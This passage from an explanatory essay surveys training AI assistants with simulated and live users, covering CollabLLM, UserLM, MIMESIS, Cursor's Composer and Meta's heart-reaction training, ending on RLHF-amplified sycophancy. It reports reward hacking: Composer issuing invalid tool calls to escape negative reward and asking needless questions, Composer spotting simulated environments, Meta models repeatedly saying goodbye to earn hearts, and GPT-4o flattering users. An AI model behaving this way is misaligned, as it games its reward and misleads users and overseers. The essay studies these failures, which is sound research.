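A = (R − average score in the group) / (standard deviation of the scores in the group)

In this invented group of four, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.41.

| What happens | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks about earlier complaints, then writes a final warning | 0.9 | +1.23 |
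| The model writes a first notice, the tenant objects, and the model corrects it | 0.7 | +0.74 |
| The model writes a first notice and the tenant gives up | 0 | −0.98 |
| The model writes a different first notice and the tenant gives up | 0 | −0.98 |

Training raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the first two conversations and lowers it for the last two. The simulator's messages stay in the context, but the update does not train the model to write them, and the simulator itself does not change. For each token, the quantity to maximise is

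min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the value Phan and colleagues used, if a token in the first conversation started at a probability of 10%, this batch gives no further incentive to raise it above 12%. This prevents a few lucky conversations from changing the model too much.

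GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of conversations. If all four succeed equally well, or all fail, every advantage is zero. The simulated user therefore has to be difficult enough that some attempts fail, but cooperative enough that others succeed.

Scoring the whole conversation also rewards mistakes that the model later corrected. In the second conversation, the unsuitable first notice gets the same +0.74 as the correction. Over many conversations this partly evens out, since first notices average −0.41 in this group. Phan and colleagues follow UserRL, a 2025 framework with eight training environments, which Qian and colleagues used to study how to divide credit between turns. Each reply gets credit only for rewards from that turn onwards, and each turn of delay reduces a reward by a fifth.

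### CollabLLM and the value of a single reply

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, estimate directly how much one reply contributes. They fix the conversation so far and a candidate reply, simulate what follows three times, and average the results. Each simulated conversation receives the score

R = task score − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity score

The task score compares the final document, program or answer with a reference. The second term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write. For programming and mathematics λ is 0.0005, so the penalty is 0.5 at 1,000 tokens. It stops growing at 2,000 tokens. For the interactivity score, a judge model rates the assistant's engagement from 0 to 1. The average estimates Q^π, except that the simulation stops after two further turns to save computing time, so a question whose benefit appears only later gets too little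 credit.

In one example, a user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote a program that also removed punctuation and common words, without asking whether the user wanted that. Another reply first asked about the user's preferences. A judge rating helpfulness preferred the program. Both replies scored zero on a test of the code, because the program was wrong and the question contained no code. After two or three more simulated turns, the question scored much higher because the user's answers led to a correct program.

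To build a training set, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write several candidate replies at each turn and GPT-4o mini play the user. They ranked the candidates by estimated value and continued the conversation from the best one. They then trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two learned offline from about 500 stored conversations per task, one by imitating the best replies (supervised fine-tuning) and the other with DPO on the ranked pairs. To make the other two, they trained these models further online with new replies and new simulated continuations, using PPO for the supervised model and online DPO for the DPO model.

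| Version | Similarity to target document (BLEU) | Programs that passed their tests | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original model prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

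Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the prompted model. In mathematics, for example, the 32% gain was a rise from 12.5% to 16.5%. Offline DPO achieved between 65% and 78% of online DPO's improvement over the prompted model. Most of the benefit did not require live conversation during training, because the stored rankings already reflected how the simulated user would react, much like the look-ahead labels of Zhang, Knox and Choi.

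The trained model also asked for clarification more often on a reading test it had not trained on. It did so for 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. They report 17.6% higher satisfaction with CollabLLM. People spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the prompted model, which often asked needless questions. One participant praised CollabLLM for raising things they had never considered, while another complained of having to repeat information.

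This is good evidence that training against a simulated user can help real users. It does not show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead, because no participant used a model trained the same way but on immediate rewards. Only the simulated experiments included that comparison, and looking ahead did better in them. Participants also had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the time savings may not carry over to people who can stop when they like.

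### How role-play users differ from people

CollabLLM prompted GPT-4o mini to play the user and told it to be vague at first, make little effort and occasionally make mistakes. Such instructions only partly overcome a model's training as an assistant, which rewards clear, complete and polite text.

In Dou and colleagues' tutoring conversations, people wrote 15.5 words per message, while GPT-4o playing a student wrote 89.5. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, divided users' requests into separate pieces of information. Real users gave 56% of these in their first message, while two leading role-play models gave 70% to 77%. An assistant trained with these simulated users gets less practice at finding out what a request leaves out.

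Role-play users also cooperate too readily. In one customer-service task, the user was instructed to exchange a desk lamp and be reluctant to share personal information. The real participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode before giving them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, playing the same customer, gave both when asked.

Phan and colleagues compared real and simulated users on τ-bench, a test of customer service with software tools. The GPT-5.5 agent's success rate was 63.6% with real users and between 82.4% and 84.4% when three frontier models played the users, cutting its failures by more than half. Smaller Qwen models not trained as simulators made the tasks too hard, and the success rate fell by 15 to 16 points. Every simulator trained for the purpose produced a success rate within 10.3 points of the rate with real users.

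An overly easy user also slows learning, because the model learns nothing from a GRPO group in which all four conversations succeed. If every conversation either succeeded or failed and every task were equally hard, this would happen in 16% of groups at a 63.6% success rate and in 47% at an 83% success rate.

### Learning to write like a user

A fine-tuned simulator learns from conversation logs to predict the user's next message, rather than the assistant's, given a short description of the user's intent and the conversation so far. Naous, Laban and colleagues trained UserLM-8B this way on WildChat conversations in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025). UserLM-8B sounds more like a person than role-play models do, but it often strays from the task or stops before it has conveyed the intent it was given.

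Its successor, UserLM-2.0, comes from Gul and colleagues at Microsoft and Cornell. They first fine-tuned a model on users' messages and then applied GRPO with the reward

quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is zero if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and one otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the simulator communicates. Termination rewards ending the conversation once everything has been said and penalises ending it earlier. For naturalness, a small classifier predicts whether a real person wrote the user's messages, given only those messages and the intent.

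The classifier also has to keep learning, because with a fixed classifier the simulator reached the highest naturalness score within 75 steps by writing longer messages and holding shorter conversations. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output.

They count a conversation as valid if it has none of those basic faults, ends properly, covers at least 80% of the requirements, and is classified as human-written by at least one of three detectors.

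| User | Requirements covered | Convinced at least one detector | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, role-playing | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

Reinforcement learning mainly improved how well UserLM-2.0 stays on task. Its effect on naturalness is less clear than the table suggests. A detector trained to recognise each simulator gave the model's conversations an average 25.3% chance of being real before reinforcement learning and 9.4% afterwards. A general detector's estimate also fell, from 50.7% to 36.1%. Only Pangram, a commercial detector, rated the messages more human after reinforcement learning. Complex tasks also remain difficult. When the user had seven requirements to communicate, only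 12.6% of conversations were valid.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a simulator to imitate a particular person. A judge model sees some of the person's earlier messages and two possible next messages, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1, if the real message seems more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

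r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

Training used GRPO with four candidate messages at a time. Without the cap at 5, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. The usual alternative to a judge's rating is to reward similarity to what the person wrote, although they might reasonably have written many other things.

In a test with 360 people, participants chose the simulated chat message over the real one 57% of the time when the simulator was trained with the Turing reward, 50% when it was trained on similarity, and 49% when it was trained only by imitation. On Reddit comments, the Turing and similarity rewards did about equally well, at 50% and 52%. A rate above 50% is not necessarily a success, because the simulator may match people's idea of how a human writes better than real humans do. The test covered only single messages, not a user's behaviour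 over a whole conversation.

Gul and colleagues found that using a language model to judge naturalness was worse than having no naturalness reward. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' success, because the two teams measured different things. Gul and colleagues used trained detectors, which can pick up statistical traces that readers miss, while Wang and colleagues used another language model and human readers. For training an assistant, such traces may matter less than whether the simulated user reveals information at a realistic pace. Wang and colleagues leave the training of assistants to future work.

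### Simulators that rate the assistant

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, have the simulator evaluate the assistant as well as reply to it. Before each message, the simulator privately writes a thought and a rating from 1 to 5, and notes whether the assistant followed the instruction and whether the user's reaction is criticism, praise or neither. If the reaction is criticism or praise, it also summarises the feedback in a few words. The rating can serve as the reward, so training needs no separate judge. The team reports that assistants trained this way were competitive with those trained using an outside judge, and that training took less than half the computation.

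Gemini 3.1 Pro created the training data by reading WildChat conversations and inferring what each user had thought. It labelled 84.6% of reactions neutral, 14.2% critical and 1.3% praise. The simulator therefore learns a model's interpretation of users, and ThoughtTrace found that models often miss what users privately think.

On held-out conversations, the largest simulator's ratings correlated at 0.45 with the reference ratings. A role-playing model of the same size reached 0.42, and Gemini reached 0.49. Gemini also produced the reference ratings, so its lead is hard to interpret. Naous and colleagues report that their simulators' ratings also agreed better with real users' ratings than those of role-playing models of the same size did.

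Larger role-play models did not write more like people. On a measure of how closely language statistics match those of human text, where 1 is a perfect match, Gemma 3 scored 0.59 with 4 billion parameters and 0.51 with 27 billion. The 27-billion-parameter version trained with private evaluations scored 0.85.

Using the simulator's own rating as the reward saves computation but removes an independent check. If the model being trained produces a phrase that the simulator responds to too favorably, the same error can affect both the simulated user's next message and the reward.

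### MIMESIS

MIMESIS combines several of these ideas. Phan and colleagues trained versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters in three stages:

1. The model learned to predict users' next messages from 21.2 million examples.
2. It learned to write a private thought before each message, using people's notes from 2,155 ThoughtTrace conversations.
3. It practised 24 simulation tasks with reinforcement learning, including one devoted to difficult user behaviour.

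The second stage was necessary because ordinary logs contain no reasoning. On the MISTAKES test, the original 9-billion-parameter model wrote a median of 540 words of reasoning before answering. After training only on users' messages, it wrote a median of 56 words, and its accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.7%. The full MIMESIS training restored both the length of its reasoning and its accuracy.

For the task on difficult behaviour, GPT-5.6 searched the ThoughtTrace conversations for recurring patterns and grouped them into 13 types.

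| Behaviour | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Hidden criteria | Judges an answer by a standard they never stated |
| Moving goalposts | Adds or tightens requirements after the assistant has made progress |
| Withheld clarification | Answers a clarifying question only partly or not at all |
| Impossible request | Keeps asking for something after hearing that it is unavailable |
| Omission and blame | Leaves out a fact, then faults the assistant for not knowing it |
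| Abrupt switch | Changes goal before resolving the previous one |
| Stacked constraints | Adds restrictions that rule out the proposed solution |
| False premise | Presents something untrue or unsupported as fact |
| Vague impatience | Complains without saying what needs to change |
| Abandonment | Leaves a request unresolved |
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts an earlier statement without acknowledging it |
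| Overloading | Puts many demands into one message |
| Belittling | Pressures the assistant with insulting or entitled language |

Hidden criteria were the most common, with 285 cases. The simulator was trained in customer-support conversations, where a judge rewarded it for showing its assigned behaviour naturally and at a suitable moment. The reward was halved if the simulator announced the behaviour instead of showing it. The larger model did this in 41% of its first attempts. A third of the conversations had no assigned behaviour, so that the simulator would not learn to be difficult in every conversation.

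On RealUserSim, which compares simulated users with real ones, MIMESIS-9B matched real users on 94.0% of measures, while Claude Opus 5, the best role-play model, did so on 80.6%. The largest differences were in how users exchange information and pace a conversation. But in another test, a judge model still distinguished MIMESIS conversations from real ones about 89% of the time.

Phan and colleagues then used MIMESIS-9B to train Qwen3-8B as an agent in five of UserRL's eight environments. They tested the agent in all eight, with nine simulators not used in its training. Its average score was about 18.5 before training, 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 role-playing the user, and 29.5 after training with MIMESIS. Training with MIMESIS gave better results with all nine simulators, but training with GPT-5.5 achieved roughly 70% of the same gain.

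Another method raised the average to 31.1. After each exchange, a coach model reads the simulated user's private thought and next message and writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent given this note then re-scores the original reply, and training gives extra weight to tokens that the note makes more likely. The agent gets no notes when it is used after training.

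The score with Claude Opus 5 as the user calls for some caution because Opus refused to play the user in all 672 recorded turns of the persuasion environment, so every agent scored zero there however well it argued.

Phan and colleagues did not test the trained agents with people; the 63.6% figure with real users is for GPT-5.5, not an agent trained with MIMESIS. They acknowledge that all nine test users were language models and may share the same biases. So an agent could improve with all of them by learning something that works on language models but not on people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* did test how the choice of simulator affects human preference.

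### Can simulators replace people in evaluation?

A simulator doesn't need to be as accurate for evaluation as for training. If it inflates every assistant's score by 20 points, it can still rank them correctly, and an assistant that is no longer being trained doesn't learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

Dou and colleagues' simulators correlated with people's ratings at 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for documents when given detailed user profiles, and at 0.61 and 0.55 without them. Even with profiles, simulation cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation. For tutoring, the simulators needed only a description of how the student interacted, such as how long their messages were and when they asked for help. For documents, the best profile also covered the user's knowledge, preferences and writing style. Adding more detail made the simulators follow the instructions on interaction style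 less consistently.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from the model that gave the ratings. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document writing. Replacing the people with simulators therefore reduced accuracy only a little in tutoring but considerably more in writing, where users contribute more of the content. Developers could use simulators to discard weak versions of an assistant and save human tests for the closest comparisons.

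### When a lifelike user is a poor teacher

A simulator can accurately predict what a person would do and still give a model poor feedback. In one recorded conversation, an assistant told someone learning English that it had added missing commas to their sentences, but it had added none. The learner thanked it and moved on. MIMESIS also accepted the explanation, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all pointed out the mistake. MIMESIS imitated the learner better, but if the simulated user's satisfaction determined the reward, training with it would have reinforced the false explanation.

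An unrealistically helpful user can also train the wrong behavior. If a tenant always explains the three ignored complaints in the first message, the model doesn't need to ask about them. If the tenant never reveals them, the model can succeed only by luck. In the desk-lamp task, MIMESIS-9B exaggerated the customer's concern for privacy and kept refusing to prove its identity. If no permitted reply can complete a task, every conversation in a GRPO group gets a similarly low score and the model learns little.

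Simulating user reactions in realistic proportions may not be best for training. Most user reactions are neutral, so a faithful simulator would produce many conversations that reveal little about what went wrong. MIMESIS deliberately includes difficult user behaviour in two thirds of its customer-support scenarios. An assistant trained with many difficult users may handle rare problems better, but it may also question ordinary users too much. The simulator-error bound treats every departure from real behaviour as a possible source of error, so it cannot distinguish useful exaggerations from harmful ones.

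CollabLLM suggests that a simulator can be useful without being very lifelike, since people preferred an assistant trained with GPT-4o mini as the user. Its reward depended on how the final result compared with a reference, as well as on the simulated user's approval. The simulated user could therefore overlook a mistake, as a person might, and the score would still penalise it. This works when a correct program or answer exists, but an open-ended request may have no reference.

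## What happens when real users are the training environment?

A company whose assistant already has many users can train it on their reactions instead of building a simulator. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has published unusually detailed accounts of doing this.

### Learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor first applied the method to Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change to the code. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

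0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The best policy therefore shows a suggestion only when p is above 25%. To move the model towards that policy, Cursor relies on a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(π) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ], where a comes from π(· | s)

Here s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and ∇ gives the change in the model's parameters that increases a quantity fastest. The formula holds only if the current policy chose the actions. After one update, all the suggestions collected so far come from an older policy. In ordinary RLHF, a computer can generate new responses and score them with a reward model. For Tab, only a programmer can supply the reward, so Cursor has to release the updated model before it can make the next update. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

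The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests. Most of the improvement came from withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected. This is useful because unwanted suggestions are distracting, but it is a narrower gain than the acceptance rate suggests.

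### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's larger model, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argued that these environments reproduce the computer well but not the person using it. A copy of a software project responds to a command much as the original would, but any model of a user introduces errors.

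Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer, gives another reason to train outside simulations. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, recorded after the release of Composer 2, he says the model can sometimes detect that an environment is simulated and then tries tricks that earn a higher reward there.

One round of live training has five steps:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer and records how users respond to it.
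2. It converts billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards.
3. It updates the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

A round of training takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Even so, the rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch of interactions to show progress. According to Jackson and colleagues, using data from older versions would make training harder and over-optimisation more likely.

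Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, giving different users different versions. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, and its post doesn't include starting rates or margins of error. If users had previously sent dissatisfied follow-ups to 10% of responses, for example, a relative fall of 3.13% would reduce that to 9.7%.

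The first two measures may also be close to the reward. A Daily Dose of DS course on reinforcement learning gives kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups as examples of what Cursor rewards or penalises. If so, improvement on these measures would show that the training worked as designed, but it would be weaker evidence that users were better off. An edit can be kept for weeks and still contain a bug, and a user who gives up may not send a follow-up. The test also did not include a version given the same amount of extra training in simulation.

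### How Composer exploited its rewards

Training with real users eliminates the simulator's errors but not errors in the reward. Cursor found two ways Composer got a higher reward without doing better work.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model has a 30% chance of success. An attempt with valid calls then receives −0.4 on average, while an invalid call receives 0. Discarded examples cannot directly reinforce anything, but each penalised failure makes the valid calls that led to it less likely, which can make invalid calls more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting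 invalid calls as negative examples.

The second involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could lower its score by writing bad code but not by asking a question. Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate fell. In the tenant example, asking stopped being worthwhile once enough tenants wanted the same letter. Composer's reward had no such turning point, so it still had an incentive to ask even when the request was clear enough. Cursor changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised, but it has not published the new formula.

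Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas users who need working code will object. This is true only of failures that users notice and the company records. Cursor discovered Composer's excessive questions by monitoring how often it edited code, a measure Cursor's engineers had to choose.

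### Meta's training on heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts as a reward. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one, but Meta has enough traffic to supply many examples. The team chose hearts partly because they are easy to interpret and partly because they were associated with continued use. New users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point larger share of messages on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

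The team trained a reward model on a million logged replies to predict whether a user would add a heart. They raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% to give the model enough positive examples. To test it, they used ten chat models that had not been directly trained to earn hearts, and averaged the reward model's scores for each one's replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions Meta had measured when it tested the chat models on users. The reward model could therefore predict which new version would attract more hearts, at least among versions that had not learned to exploit it.

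Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same helpfulness and safety rewards, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, but gave different weights to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
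| Increase in heart reactions | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained for hearts. The paper's introduction describes the 28% gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in helpfulness. The team considered the lower weight a better balance. But the gain at that weight is much less certain than the 28% gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats all prompts as independent although one person may send many.

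The trained models became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models also tried to end conversations. Users often add a heart to a pleasant farewell, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The version with the highest weight on the heart reward sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many questions at the end of their replies. Many of these questions were routine offers of further help, so the loss may be small, but the effect is the opposite of Composer's, where the reward made asking safer than acting.

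The reward model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data for safety barely helped with refusals, so the team relied on the separate safety reward.

Meta's method lies between offline and interactive training. It learns from users' reactions to earlier models' replies, but its reinforcement learning relies on a frozen reward model, as in ordinary RLHF. It differs from RLHF mainly in that the stored judgments come from users. Users see the new model only after training, when their responses are used to test it. Composer's users, in contrast, react to each new version, and their reactions are used to train the next one.

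### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

Another Meta team repeated a slower version of this loop for more than a year. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After releasing a version, the team sampled its conversations, had annotators compare possible replies, updated the reward models and trained the next version. The reinforcement learning was again static-context training.

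Meta tested each of the last eight versions on users for seven days. Seven of the eight increased both the breadth of engagement (roughly, how regularly people used the product) and its depth (how much active users used it). The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These results show that the loop could repeatedly increase engagement, as it was designed to, though more engagement doesn't necessarily mean that people benefited.

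In one experiment on distribution shift, the team trained the same starting model twice, once on conversations with the latest version and once on conversations with earlier versions. Training on the recent conversations produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth in a live test than training on the older ones. This is evidence that the histories in static-context training should come from a model close to the current one, although the recent conversations may also have covered more current topics.

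Human judgments became outdated too. A reward model trained on comparisons collected up to mid-November 2024 agreed with only 61.9% of the choices annotators made about stored conversations in a late-December batch. Adding that batch to its training raised agreement to 74.2%. When the annotators had themselves talked with the characters, agreement rose from 54.6% to 66.9%.

Version 12, the one failure, shows that a reward model can mislead even a team that tests on real users. The reward model based on user traffic gave version 12 a win rate of 70.7% over the previous version, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A reward model based on internal conversations gave it only 43.7%. In tests with users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large disagreement between the two reward models, as a warning of over-optimisation.

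Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They decided not to use these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- **Delay.** Users tended to skip the thumbs up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model learned to prefer long answers to questions.
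- **Endings.** Thumbs up often came at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the reward would have encouraged the kind of flattery that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.
- **Differences between uses.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between, say, romantic role-play and image generation, and a model could predict it from the subject without judging the reply.
- **Earlier messages.** The models gave too much weight to whether the user had seemed satisfied earlier in the conversation.

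The team used the predictions only to help choose good replies for supervised fine-tuning. Annotators' preferences remained the main reward because the team could control their quality. Although millions of users were available, Meta relied on paid annotators for most of the training signal and on users for fresh conversations and a final test.

Updating a model from users' live reactions seems easier when a single click captures most of what matters. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests search queries on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. In a ten-day A/B test, daily reinforcement learning from live clicks consistently raised the click-through rate of its suggestions.

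### The limits of learning from live users

Cursor has an advantage over most chat services because its users reveal their opinions as they work, by accepting or ignoring suggestions and keeping or undoing edits. A chat user may read an answer and give no sign of what they thought of it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) notes that chat systems have little equivalent of the clicks that search engines learn from, and cites evidence that asking for feedback too often makes users less satisfied. It investigates mouse movements and eye tracking as substitutes, though using them would mean collecting much more personal data.

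The users who do react are also a biased sample. Hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so a model trained on them learns little about what a user with a tax question wants. Reactions were so few that even with a million prompts for each version, Meta could measure the change in heart reactions only to within about nine percentage points.

A written reaction contains more information but can be hard to apply. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that one message from a user may call for several changes that suit different circumstances, or may give no reliable reason to change the model. A programmer who tells Composer to stop adding comments may dislike comments in general or only in that file.

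Live training also makes poor use of each task. In a simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and GRPO compares the attempts. A real user makes a request once. With one attempt, the group's average is that attempt's own score, so the advantage is always zero. The developer has to compare the result with results from other users' requests, some of which were much easier. This is one reason the batches must be large. Cassano also says in the Sequoia Capital interview that keeping the data on-policy leaves expensive processors idle while Cursor waits for users' responses.

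A bad attempt in live training can spoil someone's work, while one in a simulation wastes only computing time. Meta typically gave a test version to 10% of eligible users for a week, which limited but did not prevent the harm from failures like version 12. The model also has to be good before live training starts, because people will not use a poor one or give feedback on it. Cursor therefore teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation first. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies infrastructure for Composer's training, calls live training the "cherry on top".

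Developers can avoid some of these problems by measuring users' behaviour once and building the result into a simulation. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that looks for bugs in code. The team recorded how long internal testers of an early version waited before switching to something else, then set the penalty for a slow answer according to the share of testers who would already have left. For example, if half had left after 20 seconds, a 20-second answer would receive about half the maximum penalty. The team first trained the model to find bugs and added this penalty later, because training for both from the start could produce a fast model that missed real bugs. No live user had to try the versions that failed, but the penalty reflects only the habits of the people measured.

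Consent limits which interactions a company can use. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on code, prompts and editor actions when a user has switched off Privacy Mode, and does not train on customer data when it is on. Companies with confidential code have the strongest reason to switch it on, so Composer may learn less from work like theirs. Other services use data unless the user opts out. Anthropic switched Claude from opt-in to opt-out consent in September 2025, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) describes a similar rule. Opt-out consent provides much more data, but some of it comes from people who never noticed the setting.

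Storing and sharing users' work creates its own risks. In November 2026, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reported that an attacker had obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. The incident involved data that Cursor stored and shared, although the company said the vast majority of customers were unaffected. The company that holds the data can also change owners. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* concerns a period in 2026 when SpaceX was acquiring Cursor. A user who agreed to let one company learn from their code may not have expected another to receive it.

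Longer tasks may change live training most. When Cursor described its loop, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect users of more capable agents to check in every few hours or less often. These users would give feedback less often, but it would be more informative because they would judge a finished piece of work. By September 2026, Lindh's *Introducing Projects* had described a Cursor feature that keeps track of work over months and delegates tasks to thousands of agents.

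A single judgment of a long task gives little indication of which steps were good. Cursor explains in its account of Composer 2.5 that one mistaken call hardly affects the final reward in a run with hundreds of tool calls. Its remedy, which resembles the coach used with MIMESIS, is to insert a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and use it to correct the model for that turn only.

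Long tasks also make it harder to keep data on-policy. If Cursor released a new version every five hours, a user's feedback on a week-long task would apply to a model more than 30 versions old. Cassano says Cursor is still shortening its loop to make training more stable, but will eventually have to lengthen it as tasks get longer.

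## Does learning from users' reactions teach a model to please or manipulate them?

A model rewarded when users react well can earn that reward by helping them or by changing their mood, beliefs or standards. Suppose the tenant with the broken heater rates each reply. The model may get a good rating for writing a letter that gets the heater repaired. It may also get one for praising the tenant's clumsy draft, falsely claiming that the landlord must respond within a day, or saying that such letters rarely work, which makes a poor one seem good enough.

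Sycophancy means flattering users, or agreeing with them when the model should correct them. Manipulation goes further, for example by hiding facts to steer what a user does. A model can learn either without intending to, because training makes a reply more likely if a good reaction followed it, whatever caused the reaction. In interactive training, the model's replies also affect the user's later messages and final rating.

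### How training amplifies a small bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. The exact solution to the RLHF objective weights each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Agreement therefore becomes more common if the average of exp(r/β) is higher among replies that agree with the user than among replies that correct them.

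Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, every agreeing reply scores 1.5, and every correction scores 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, judges with these scores prefer agreement in only 62% of comparisons. After training with β = 0.5, the model agrees 40% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it agrees 97% of the time. When β is small, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can also make the model agree more often, even if corrections score higher on average.

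Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreeing with a mistaken user above correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Optimisation can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, depending on which replies the reward model scores higher.

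### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

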